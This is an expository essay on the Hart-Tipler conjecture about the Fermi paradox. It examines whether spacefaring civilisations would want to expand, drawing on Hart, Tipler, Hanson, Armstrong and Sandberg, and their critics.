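# The Hart-Tipler conjecture and the motives of spacefaring civilisations

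## What Hart and Tipler argued, and where motives enter

The Hart-Tipler conjecture is the inference that, because no extraterrestrials or their probes are here, no other technological civilisation has arisen in our galaxy. It is one answer to the Fermi paradox, the tension between arguments that extraterrestrial civilisations should be common and the absence of any sign of them. Those arguments start from the galaxy's roughly hundred billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun. If even a tiny share of these stars gave rise to beings with technology like ours, some of those beings have had a very long time to travel, and it is odd that none have arrived.

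The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) that there are no other civilisations. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued this more forcefully in *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980). Both had to assume something about what other civilisations would want, because a civilisation that could cross interstellar space but never wanted to would leave the solar system as empty as one that never existed.

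### Fermi's question

People usually credit the argument to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked something like "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, thinks this is a mistake. His main evidence is letters that Eric Jones collected in 1984 from the three surviving lunch guests, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. The conversation had begun with flying saucers and whether they could travel faster than light. York remembered Fermi concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, that civilisations might always judge it not worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered him doubting that extraterrestrials exist or calling their absence a paradox.

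Gray traces the phrase "Fermi's paradox" to a 1977 paper by David Stephenson, which cites Hart. He prefers "Hart-Tipler argument" and thinks the choice of name matters. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1981, and Gray suspects that the argument has continued to discourage such searches because Fermi's name lends it authority.

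Gray seems to be right about who published first. Fermi's own beliefs are less certain, because the letters record memories from 34 years earlier, and the suggestion that civilisations die young comes fairly close to doubting that anyone is out there now. York's phrase about effort also matters for motives, because it explains the silence by what civilisations want rather than what they can do.

### Hart's argument by elimination

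Hart began with the observation that "there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now", which he called Fact A. He thought astronomers had neglected it because nobody had made it with an instrument. He allowed that visitors might have come in the past, provided none had settled. He reasoned that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the galaxy, as humans have colonised the Earth. Because they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

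Hart himself said that this version was too loose, since something else might explain Fact A. So he sorted the rival explanations into four classes, which he meant to cover every plausible alternative, and tried to refute each one.

According to physical explanations, interstellar travel is infeasible. At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to Sirius takes 88 years. Hart answered that travellers might spend the trip in suspended animation, live much longer than we do, send robots with frozen embryos, or raise several generations on board. He also calculated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc², and Hart assumed that only a third of that would become kinetic energy. Setting 0.005 M equal to 0.007 F/3 gives F = 2.14 M, so the ship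 and its fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. But the ship also has to stop at the far end, and it must first bring its braking fuel up to speed, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice. The total mass at launch is about 9.9 M, of which roughly 9 M is fuel. The calculation suggests that a ship could carry enough fuel, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build such an efficient fusion rocket, or a ship that still works after a century.

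In sociological explanations, extraterrestrials could come to Earth but have chosen not to, or lack the interest or the organisation. Hart's examples were civilisations that are absorbed in spiritual contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear war, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. He replied that any such explanation has to apply to every civilisation at every stage of its history.

Temporal explanations hold that other civilisations are on their way but have not had time to get here. Hart asked how long humans would need to spread across the galaxy. In his scenario, we send expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out its own. If the colonies don't pause between voyages, the frontier moves outward at the speed of the ships. At a tenth of light speed, it crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about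 as long as a voyage takes before launching the next, the time roughly doubles, to 1.3 million years.

Hart rounded this up to 2 million years and used that as his unit of time. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 units. For lateness to explain Fact A, the first species with the inclination and ability to travel between the stars must have taken some 5,000 units to appear, and the next one (us) must have followed less than one unit later. Hart thought this would be a remarkable coincidence, possible but highly unlikely. Because he specified "inclination" as well as ability, any number of older civilisations that never wanted to travel between the stars would make no difference to this calculation.

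The galaxy's whole age overstates the time available, since planets like the Earth needed time to form. A better measure is the median age of Earth-like planets, which Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reports as about 6.4 billion years, some 1.9 billion more than the Earth's. On Hart's scale, the typical such planet has a head start of about 950 units, so the coincidence is smaller but still large. This reasoning assumes that civilisations appear at unrelated dates. Ćirković discusses one reason that might not hold, which is that a gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from an exploding or merging star) could cause mass extinctions across much of the galaxy. If such bursts set back life on many planets at once, the survivors would all have had about as long to develop as we have, and it would no longer be surprising for civilisations to arise at nearly the same time.

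The last class of explanations holds that aliens visited Earth in the past. If they came within the last 5,000 years, and came as soon as they were able, their arrival would fall within 1/400 of a time-unit of our own space age, a worse coincidence than the one Hart had just rejected. If they could have come much earlier, we need an explanation for why they all waited. A visit 50 million years ago involves no coincidence, but it does not explain why no one came later and stayed. Hart treated the claim that aliens are here now in flying saucers as a denial of Fact A and did not pursue it.

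Hart concluded that Fact A is strong evidence that we are the first civilisation in our galaxy. He added that an extensive radio search is probably a waste of money, and that our descendants will probably occupy most of the galaxy's habitable planets. However, he granted that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves, and that our descendants might meet a few that never chose to travel, though he expected the number to be small and perhaps zero. He was arguing mainly against the idea that thousands of advanced civilisations are scattered through the galaxy.

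### Tipler's machines

Hart's settlers were living beings, and he gave robots barely a sentence, while Tipler based his argument on machines. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a reply to Tipler, the biologist Ornstein (1982) says the change was meant to avoid the fragility of humanoid colonists and the expense of supporting them.

The machine is now called a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a universal constructor is possible in theory. Given materials and a program, such a device can build anything, including itself. Tipler remarked that human beings are already universal constructors, specialised for the surface of the Earth. He assumed that any species able to signal between the stars would also have rockets at least as good as ours and would soon have a constructor with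 human-level intelligence. Computer experts at the time expected one within a century. He thought humanity's rockets were already good enough to start exploring the galaxy at once, and that only such computers were missing.

Tipler's probe would brake on arrival and look for raw material in asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around nearly any star. It would copy itself and its rocket, launch the copies towards the nearest stars, then study the system and report home. It could also settle the system by building a space habitat, synthesising fertilised eggs from stored genetic information and leaving robots to raise the children.

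Tipler assumed that probes would travel at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light, which the chemical rockets of his day could reach by swinging past Jupiter and firing their engines close to the Sun. At that speed, a trip to one of the nearest stars takes at least ten thousand years, so the time spent copying probes hardly matters. The frontier advances about 0.0003 light-years a year, and the probes fill the galaxy in roughly 300 million years. He also gave a faster case, in which probes travel at a twentieth of light speed between stars 5 light-years apart, taking 100 years, and then spend another 100 years making copies. The frontier then moves 5 light-years every 200 years and crosses the galaxy in 4 million years.

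Low cost was a large part of the appeal. A fast nuclear-powered probe would have cost roughly the annual output of the United States. Tipler put the cost of a slow one at under a billion dollars and thought sending three would make total failure very unlikely, for a total of about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. That is less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon, of the kind SETI planners had in mind, for several hundred years. The sender pays only for the first few probes, since the rest build themselves "with no further expense to the original species", in the English text that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes. But the cheap probes would send back no news from another star for about ten thousand years, so the sender has to want that news enough to wait.

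Later estimates vary widely. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial in a special issue on the subject, summarises a calculation by Ellery in which probes colonise the galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years. Centauri Dreams reports Jason Wright's estimate that a wave of probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star within 2 billion years. All of these times are shorter than the age of the galaxy, but Hart's coincidence depends on how much shorter, which writers often don't discuss. The last column below shows 10 billion years divided by each figure.

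| Estimate | What spreads | Time to cover the galaxy | Times this fits into 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Settlers at a tenth of light speed, with pauses | 2 million years (rounded up) | 5,000 |
| Tipler, fast probes | Probes at a twentieth of light speed | 4 million years | 2,500 |
| Tipler, slow probes | Probes on 1970s rockets | 300 million years | about 33 |
| Ellery | Probes, 24 generations | about 1 million years | about 10,000 |
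| Wright | Probes at Voyager-like speed | up to 2 billion years | 5 |

So Tipler's modest rockets come at a price. They make expansion easier to believe in, but they also make it easier to believe that the expanders are still on their way. A coincidence of one in 33 is unlikely without being absurd, and one in five is nothing much. (Tipler could reply that slow probes would build fast ones once they arrived, which would bring the time back down.)

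From the absence of probes Tipler drew a number. He used the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how common civilisations are, in the form

p = f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c

Here p is the chance that a given star system produces a species that attempts interstellar communication. It is the product of five factors: the chance that the star has planets, the number of habitable planets if it does, the chance that life arises on one, the chance that life becomes intelligent, and the chance that the intelligent species tries to communicate within about 5 billion years of life's beginning. Tipler counted around 10¹¹ systems old enough for all this to have happened. If none produced such a species, p is presumably no more than about 10⁻¹¹. Astronomers usually put the first factor at 0.1 to 1 and the second at 1, so the product of the other three is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

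He presented this as a result that doesn't depend on biology or sociology, apart from the assumption that communicating species take up interstellar travel, which is a big exception. The ceiling applies to the product, so we can't tell from an empty solar system which of its factors is small. Life may almost never start, or it may start often but rarely lead to a species that wants to communicate with others, since f_c depends partly on that wish.

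Tipler also went further than Hart by extending the argument beyond the galaxy. His 1980 paper ends by suggesting that a universe may need some 10²⁰ stars to contain a single intelligent species, so we should not be surprised to find only one. By 1981, as Gray notes, he was arguing that we are probably alone in the universe. According to Science Frontiers' *Don't build von Neumann machines* (1982), the version he published in *Physics Today* held that the first intelligent civilisation would inevitably colonise the entire universe, in person or by machine, and that we must be the first because we detect neither kind of colonist. (Tipler's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a reply to his critics, called the *Physics Today* piece a mere précis of his longer papers.) The argument for the whole universe assumes more than the galactic one, because the colonists must also cross the gaps between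 galaxies.

### The premises, with the motive premise marked

Gray objects to the word "paradox" because the reasoning is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which one assumes a claim, derives a falsehood from it, and therefore rejects the claim. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that another technological civilisation arose in our galaxy, well before now.
2. Travel between the stars is feasible, for living crews or for machines.
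3. At least one civilisation able to spread between the stars would want to, and would keep doing so. (This is the motive premise.)
4. Once begun, the spread covers the galaxy in a time much shorter than the galaxy's age, and does not miss out the solar system.
5. Those who arrived, or their descendants or machines, would still be here, and we would have noticed them.
6. Nobody is here. (For Hart this is Fact A; for Tipler it is the absence of probes from the solar system.)

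Lines 1 to 5 together imply that somebody is here. Nobody is, so if lines 2 to 5 are true, the supposition in line 1 must be false. Hart's four classes of rival explanation correspond closely to the premises. On a physical explanation, travel is not feasible; on a sociological one, the motive premise is false; on a temporal one, there has not been enough time; and on one that proposes a past visit, the visitors did not stay. Gray's list of the argument's hidden assumptions includes feasible travel, quick filling of the galaxy, the Earth being among the colonised worlds, and colonies that last for millions of years, but not a desire to travel.

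Premise 5 is firmer for Hart than for Tipler. We would know about a settled population of aliens on Earth, but we might not know about a dormant machine among the asteroids. Ćirković says the solar system is so large that our confidence that it holds no trace of visitors is an act of faith. The engineer Robert Freitas searched some of the places near the Earth and Moon where a probe could easily hold its position and found no objects, but Centauri Dreams points out that a great deal of space remains unsearched. Tipler conceded that sufficiently advanced beings could hide if they wished.

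The motive premise is harder to satisfy when the number of civilisations in line 1 is smaller. If there were ten thousand, only one of them had to expand and keep expanding, but if there was exactly one, that particular civilisation had to do so. The argument is therefore much stronger against a galaxy with many civilisations than against one with a single other civilisation, which fits Hart's concession about a few stay-at-home civilisations.

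"Would keep doing so" also means different things for Hart and Tipler. Hart's frontier advances because colony after colony decides to launch its own ships, over more than half a million years. Tipler's civilisation has to decide only once, because its probes then carry on by themselves, and he pointed out that they would continue even if the civilisation died out. His argument therefore depends less on motive and more on engineering. Gray objects that the machines must follow their orders for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving. Tipler's later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) states the assumption without qualification, claiming that intelligent life will inevitably expand off its home planet and that once the expansion begins "it will never stop".

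"Hart-Tipler conjecture" normally refers to an inference from absence. For example, the conference abstract *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* uses its version of the name for the inference that there are no extraterrestrials because there are no probes in the solar system. Critics say the argument assumes that all intelligent species share our Darwinian motives, but the name does not refer to that assumption. Darwinian motives are drives, such as growth, dispersal and competition, that a lineage has because ancestors with them left more descendants. A Professor Harrison told The Independent in 1997 that the argument "assumes that extraterrestrials have the same motivations as human beings."

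Hart wrote that he did not intend the human record as proof that all extraterrestrials must behave as we have, so the charge that he projected human motives onto them is wrong. Tipler is more open to that charge because he gave biological reasons for expecting a wish to expand. But the inference does not depend on why a civilisation expands. It could do so out of curiosity, from fear of a dying star, or because nobody ever cancelled an instruction to expand.

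### Expansion without hostility

Some writers call expanding civilisations "aggressive", which confuses expansion with hostility. Expansion is the continued settlement or occupation of new star systems, whatever the settlers' attitude to others. Hostility is readiness to destroy or displace other intelligent beings. A civilisation could settle every empty system without harming anyone, or stay in its home system and attack anything that approached.

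Hart's argument requires only that civilisations expand. Fact A is about who lives on Earth, and for nearly all of the planet's history settlers would have found no intelligent beings to displace. Tipler explicitly argued that a species could launch probes and found colonies without taking territory from any other species, intelligent or not, and that species might agree to build their habitats only around stars without inhabited planets.

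That last suggestion weakens the argument, though. If expanding civilisations keep their colonies away from living worlds, they would leave the solar system alone, so the lack of colonists here would not show that they do not exist. Tipler could still appeal to probes, which could explore an inhabited system without settling it. He argued that if such probes exist, they probably arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life and, with no one to hide from, would have left the asteroid belt full of debris.

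## The case that spacefaring civilisations will expand

People who accept the motive premise have given three main reasons for it. A species might inherit a drive to spread from the organisms it evolved from. Colonies that establish further colonies might eventually outnumber those that don't, whatever the first settlers wanted. Or a civilisation with no such drive might expand as a precaution, to outlive its star or to stop a rival from expanding first. Only the first argument requires civilisations to start with an evolved drive to spread.

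### Inheritance

Tipler gave the biological argument in his 1980 paper. He wrote that all living things have a dispersal phase, shaped by natural selection, in which they tend to move into new environments. Organisms usually spread as far as their genetic make-up allows. An intelligent species is limited by its technology instead, so it should spread between the stars once it can make the trip. Tipler expected this of at least some intelligent species, and of at least some groups within them, and one group with one working probe would be enough to start the expansion.

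Tipler relied here on the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our own development is typical. SETI supporters already applied it when they assumed that other civilisations would have radio. Tipler thought they could not then reject it for dispersal, which he saw in every species on Earth.

Tipler aimed much of his case at a civilisation that SETI supporters found easy to imagine, one that broadcasts to the stars for centuries but never travels to them. He thought that almost any reason for broadcasting was a better reason for sending a probe. A probe doesn't have to guess which frequency the other side is listening on. If all else failed, it could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long and put it in orbit around the other species' planet. The first civilisation in the galaxy might also broadcast for millions of years without an answer, whereas a probe would send back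 information about another star system within 100 to 10,000 years, whether or not the system was inhabited. He recalled that in the early twentieth century, when many people believed in Martians, the Harvard astronomer W. H. Pickering suggested signalling to them with a mirror half a mile square. In the end we learned about Mars by sending probes. This part of the argument requires only curiosity about other stars, not an inherited drive, so it doesn't apply to a species that lacks that curiosity.

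Tipler expected the drive to expand to weaken eventually. He borrowed a distinction from the ecologists MacArthur and Wilson, who had studied how species colonise islands. In a new environment, organisms do best by reproducing as fast as possible at the expense of everything else (the r-strategy). In a full one, they do better by reproducing less and looking after their surroundings (the K-strategy). He expected a star system to send out many probes when newly settled and only a few when old, and he thought Western society was already beginning to make the same change.

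Eric Jones and Barham Smith accepted the biology but thought it counted against Tipler's probes. In a 1982 letter in *Physics Today*, they asked what "self-respecting product of Darwinian evolution" would give the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry human genes there. They expected human migrants to follow close behind any probes, and in their simulations our descendants filled the galaxy within 100 million years. If dispersal is a drive to leave descendants, it seems to fit Hart's settlers better than Tipler's probes, unless the probes also raise children at their destination, as Tipler proposed, or the senders come to see the machines themselves as offspring.

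Other correspondents questioned whether any civilisation would commit the resources to send probes. The astronomer Frank Drake complained that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. He calculated that one probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century, and thought any sensible civilisation would rather use it to improve its own planetary system. The physicist Michael Gerver could easily believe that the chance of a species spending 30 billion dollars on something with no return for 10,000 years was below 10⁻¹⁰, a number as small as Tipler's upper limit on the last three factors of the Drake equation. If Gerver was right, unwillingness alone could explain the absence of probes, even with intelligent life on every habitable planet.

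Tipler replied that the price would fall. He estimated that a fast probe able to stop at its target would cost about 10¹⁴ dollars. But raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for two centuries, and if that continued for another 400 years, the same probe would cost 10¹¹ dollars. A civilisation spread across its solar system might also have ten to a hundred times as many people to share the cost. Paying for the probe would then be about as hard as raising between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ dollars in 1982, when the American defence budget was 2 × 10¹¹ dollars. This is a decent answer to Drake. It also partly answers Gerver, because a civilisation that can afford fast probes doesn't have to wait 10,000 years. At a tenth of light speed, news from the nearest star would come back in about half a century.

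In 2007, Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* went further, replacing dispersal with survival as the motive for expansion. The paper calls it a "reasonable Darwinian assumption" that survival will be a central motivation of every intelligent species. The Sun will engulf the Earth within about 6 billion years, and any species on a watery planet faces something similar, so those that want to survive must leave. Tipler says that only the speed of light limits them after that. No government could restrain a whole galaxy, because its orders would take too long to arrive. He argues that even a government with that power would have to allow expansion, because life needs energy to survive and any final limit on how much matter it may use would eventually kill it.

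The later argument is weaker than the earlier one. Natural selection favours traits that helped an animal's ancestors leave offspring, such as hunger, fear and care for the young. It has had no opportunity to favour a wish for the species to outlast its star. A species with this wish would also need only one new home when its star died, or perhaps a few for safety, and could then stop expanding. Tipler extends the argument from a few stars to all of them by claiming that the laws of physics require intelligent life to survive until the end of time, which is much harder to accept than the death of the Sun. His 1980 claim that some groups in some species will want to disperse assumes far less and is all the motive premise initially requires.

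### Selection among colonies

The economist Robin Hanson made the second argument briefly in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998). The title is his term for whatever makes it unlikely that dead matter leads to a visibly expanding civilisation. He wrote that colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate" end up outnumbered by the rest. He did not need to assume that most colonists, or their ancestors, wanted to expand.

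Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 colonies and only one of them is expansionist. Each expansionist colony founds another every 10,000 years, so their number doubles in that time. The other 999 survive but never found new colonies. After ten doublings, or 100,000 years, there are 1,024 expansionist colonies, so the two groups are about equal. After another 100,000 years there are more than a million, and the others make up about one colony in a thousand. The initial rarity of expansionists makes surprisingly little difference. If they were one in a million, they would draw level after twenty doublings instead of ten.

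The example assumes that colonies vary. If none of the thousand is expansionist, doubling has nothing to work on. It also assumes that new colonies inherit the motive from the colonies that founded them. Suppose one new colony in ten loses it and stays at home from then on. The expansionists then multiply by 1.9 in each period instead of 2. They draw level about 10,000 years later than before, and eventually make up about 90 per cent of all colonies. If half of the new colonies lose the motive, the expansionists keep growing but never quite catch up, because each period adds as many stay-at-homes as expansionists. So the inheritance can be fairly sloppy, but not completely so. (For self-copying machines, it would also matter whether the copies vary at all.)

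The colonies also need room to double. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume settlers can reach grows at most as the cube of the time since they set out, and steady doubling eventually overtakes cubic growth. At that cubic rate, the volume doubles each time the elapsed time increases by about 26 per cent. A million years after the start, it would take another 260,000 years to double, while the colonies would need it to double every 10,000 years. The galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so once settlers have filled its thickness, the room grows only as the square of the time.

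Expansionists would outnumber the stay-at-homes before reaching this limit. Hart counts about a hundred stars within 20 light-years of the Sun. At that density, 2,000 colonies would fit within a radius of about 55 light-years, which is more than enough for the expansionists to match the stay-at-homes in number. With fast enough ships, a single expansionist colony and its descendants could keep doubling in number for about 370,000 years before they ran out of stars in the galaxy.

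The selection argument doesn't explain why a civilisation would start expanding, because selection can only act once there are colonies. It therefore mostly supports the second half of the motive premise, that a civilisation would keep expanding. It gives a reason to think that expansion won't die out when some settlers lose interest, because those who haven't will found the next colonies.

### Hanson's frontier

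As the stars fill up, colonies in the interior have nowhere left to send settlers, and only those near the edge can keep founding new ones. Success then depends on reaching the next empty star first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) developed a suggestion by Carl Feynman and worked out how settlers would behave after a long time under these conditions.

Hanson thought both sides in the debate about aliens had relied on hunches. Those who expected life to fill every niche assumed cheap travel, great wealth, and population growth at least as fast as in recent human history. Their opponents assumed that travel is slow and expensive, and that recent human growth is a historical aberration. Hanson instead assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies are independent enough to act on them, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever lands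 first gets it. He also assumed that the wave of settlement has travelled long enough for selection to take effect, without meeting another wave. He said these were not the only reasonable assumptions.

In the model, ships called seeds land at resource-rich places called oases, which are mostly stars. A colony grows there for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Ignoring the fixed cost of a launching site, the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

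G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources the civilisation has built up, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. R grows the longer the civilisation waits, and A grows with distance because dust and breakdowns destroy more seeds on longer trips.

Suppose a colony at the very front could launch 10,000 seeds on a short trip that half of them survive, giving it 5,000 daughter colonies. A neighbour could launch much sooner, with only 1,000 seeds, and send them so far that just one in a thousand survives. Its single daughter colony would be further ahead, and if that colony's descendants kept doing the same, they would reach the empty stars first and leave the more fertile lineage behind the front. As long as G, the average number of seeds from an oasis that survive to found a colony, is above 1, some colony can give up growth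 for more speed. The front therefore settles at the highest speed at which G is exactly 1.

Hardier seeds then become enormously valuable. If a seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a journey, one that runs half the risk per light-year has a chance of one in a million, because halving the rate of loss turns A into its square root. By the same rule, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are twice as tough again. Settlers at the front would spend very heavily on shielding, and they would leave nothing at an oasis that they could have turned into seeds. (Hence the title's burning of the commons.)

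Colonists would not necessarily set out early, though. Hanson found that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front do best to wait until growth at their oasis begins to slow, because until then they gain more by waiting than they lose. He suggested that colonists with the motives that selection favours would not leave our own solar system until economic growth, which has been speeding up over history, starts to slow. So a civilisation that stays at home while its economy grows may still expand later.

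Behind the front, each generation falls a little further back on average, stays longer at its oases and leaves more descendants. Some oases never get settlers, because seeds have trouble finding the few that are still empty. Hanson expected few colonists to remain far behind, and those few to be hurrying to catch up, with no time to talk to us or build anything we could see from a distance. His model therefore allows for lone, untouched systems like ours in large quiet regions with plenty of unused resources. This is awkward for Hart and Tipler, because the most detailed argument that expansion would continue also gives a reason why the expanders might not be here, contrary to the premise that those who arrived, or their descendants, would have stayed. Hanson did expect a wall of colonisation to be visible at some distance, and said that someone needed to check the model against what astronomers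 see.

The assumption that colonies act independently is the most open to doubt. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales, and this competition lets biologists predict so much from selection. A civilisation that fixed its rules before it scattered, and could enforce them afterwards, would be an exception. In an earlier mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) doubted that this was realistic, writing that only "unified control over the universe" could free advanced life from evolution in the long run. He was replying to Robert Bradbury's proposal that advanced life comes to prefer staying invisible and not spreading, and accused Bradbury of projecting his own desires onto everyone else. Critics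 make the same accusation about the motive premise.

Selection can also favour restraint if it acts before civilisations leave their home star systems. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued that the distances between stars force every civilisation to face the limits of growth at home, and that only those that give up material growth survive. The selection Hanson describes acts later, on colonies that have already spread. Both could be right, in which case few civilisations would leave their home systems, but any that left still seeking growth would behave as Hanson describes.

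### Prudence

A civilisation might also expand without valuing expansion for its own sake. Tipler's 1980 paper mentions that colonies would let a species survive the death of its star or a nuclear war. More matter and energy also help with almost any aim, so acquiring them is what writers on AI call an instrumental goal. These reasons could apply to a civilisation of any origin, provided that it wants to go on existing or has some large project. They are more convincing if expansion requires few resources.

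Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that expansion would take very little of a civilisation's resources, even between galaxies. They imagined a civilisation that takes Mercury apart over about 31 years, turns it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and then fires probes directly at every galaxy it can reach. In their most demanding case, the probes weigh 15 tonnes each, travel at 80 per cent of light speed and use fusion rockets to slow down. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at that speed. Sending two probes to each takes about 1.5 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so if the collectors capture a third of that and the launchers pass on half of what they receive, supplying the energy takes about six hours.

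The six-hour figure depends heavily on the mass of the part that does the copying on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. For an upper limit they used a 500-tonne design from 1980 by Freitas, which relied on far more conservative technology. At that mass, the launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is very little time on a cosmic scale but a serious commitment. They also acknowledged that if intergalactic space held ten times as much coarse dust as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

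They then asked why anyone would do it. As energy becomes more plentiful, smaller and smaller groups can manage the launch, so the whole civilisation need not agree to it. They suggested that some groups might want to settle the universe, such as space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, and total utilitarians, who would want to spread as much value as possible. Criminal or oppressed groups might want to escape. Because the universe is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough for a distant galaxy can get permanently out of reach. A government that wanted to prevent settlement or escape might have to fill most of the universe with "police probes" first, even if it had no other use for the space.

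The remaining two motives are precautionary. A supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy a civilisation confined to a few stars, and a war could destroy one confined to a single galaxy, so each has a reason to spread out. A civilisation with no wish to colonise the universe might also fear that others will, and expect them to fear the same of it, so its safest course is to move first. Tipler had suggested a version of this motive in 1980, when he wrote that a species that didn't regard other intelligent beings as people might colonise the galaxy just to stop those beings from doing so. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that there are strong reasons to expect any civilisation with the resources of one or several stars to launch such a project.

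That seems too strong. Fear of disasters is a good reason to spread to several stars, or even several galaxies, but each additional settlement adds less protection. Fear of rivals is a reason to take everything within reach, but only for a civilisation that thinks rivals are likely. One that accepted the Hart-Tipler conjecture would not worry about present competitors, though it might still worry about species that haven't evolved yet.

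The physicist Gregory Benford argued, in another of the letters printed with Ornstein's piece, that a cautious civilisation would also have to worry about its own probes. Self-reproducing machines would change as they copied themselves, and might compete with their makers for raw materials or even return to attack them. He thought a society wise enough to plan a thousand years ahead would therefore keep its machines nearby, and guessed the limit at a few hundred parsecs, or around a thousand light-years. Thousands of such societies might each expand to that limit and stop, sharing the galaxy without much overlap.

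Tipler had already suggested three ways to deal with runaway machines. The makers could tie the controlling program so closely to everything else that a copy without it wouldn't work. They could settle colonists who would destroy any machines that escaped control. Or they could accept the machines as fellow intelligent beings and heirs. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* he adds that nobody can be sure of their biological descendants either, who will also eventually stop being human. This argument may not reassure a government that is expanding to be safe, because the machines it launched to guard against others would also be beyond its control. A cautious government could therefore launch the machines or hold back, depending on which risk looks bigger.

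If expansion takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, that also weakens Hanson's argument. His settlers move in many short hops, and each hop gives selection another chance to favour speed over everything else. Probes fired straight at distant galaxies could reach nearly every star in two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think this gives colonies far less opportunity to drift towards the wasteful racing Hanson describes, and makes expansion easier to control centrally. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on their model, notes that the model isn't optimised for speed, so competition within the civilisation might still lead to other strategies.

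But expansionists can become the majority even within a few generations. If one colony in a thousand sends successful probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies, its daughter colonies will outnumber the 999 that stay home after a single generation. Having few generations only removes the slow change in motives, so the daughter colonies would resemble the colony that launched them, whatever its reasons were, instead of becoming more and more like Hanson's racers.

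## The case that the motive premise projects human history onto aliens

The arguments for expansion depend on predicting how extraterrestrials would behave, and some critics think nobody can do that. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he had enough trouble predicting the people closest to him, and could not say with any certainty what an extraterrestrial intelligence might do. In a letter printed with Ornstein's piece on Tipler, John Daugman of Harvard wrote that Tipler's aliens seemed so human that he was surprised they didn't also drive Chevys, eat Wonder Bread and belong to the Southern Baptist Church.

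Gould's objection applies equally to predictions that aliens will stay at home. It makes the motive premise uncertain but not false. This still weakens Tipler's argument, because the absence of aliens from our solar system is only weak evidence that they don't exist unless the premise is very probable.

Human history is an ambiguous guide anyway. The anthropologist Finney, in *Exponential Expansion*, accepted that our spread over the whole Earth makes us look bound for the stars, but thought the fate of individual migrations raised doubts. The planetary scientists Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, mention a Chinese emperor who approved a plan in the third century BC to send several thousand young men and women into the Eastern Ocean to look for the home of the immortals. Nobody heard from the fleet again, and the emperor complained bitterly about the cost. The travellers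 may all have died or settled in Japan.

### What a rich civilisation would buy

Drake's estimate that one probe would take a century of American energy production came from a short calculation. A probe needs mining equipment that can cope with whatever it finds and engines to slow it down, so Drake guessed that it would weigh at least hundreds of tonnes. He thought nobody would dare to propose a mission that took much longer than a lifetime, say 100 years, so the probe would have to travel at about a tenth of light speed. Its kinetic energy would then be about 10²¹ joules. If making and using the fuel wastes nine-tenths of the energy, the mission needs 10²² joules.

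He thought it more sensible to make improvements at home, such as building cities on the oceans, planting gardens in the polar regions, making other planets habitable and establishing colonies in space. He suspected that the aliens are "living a good life in their own planetary system, in huge numbers".

Tipler answered that Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because a probe could run on a series of thermonuclear explosions instead of power from Earth-based industry. A simpler answer is that Drake's own aliens would easily have enough energy for the probe. Sunlight delivers 10²² joules to the Earth about every 16 hours, and a civilisation that had filled its planetary system with colonies would have far more energy than that. Improving the home system first would therefore delay a probe but not prevent it.

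Ships with crews need much more energy. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020) cite Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of light speed would take 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. That is about six years' output from an economy of 900 billion people spread across a solar system. Many societies might refuse to spend that much energy.

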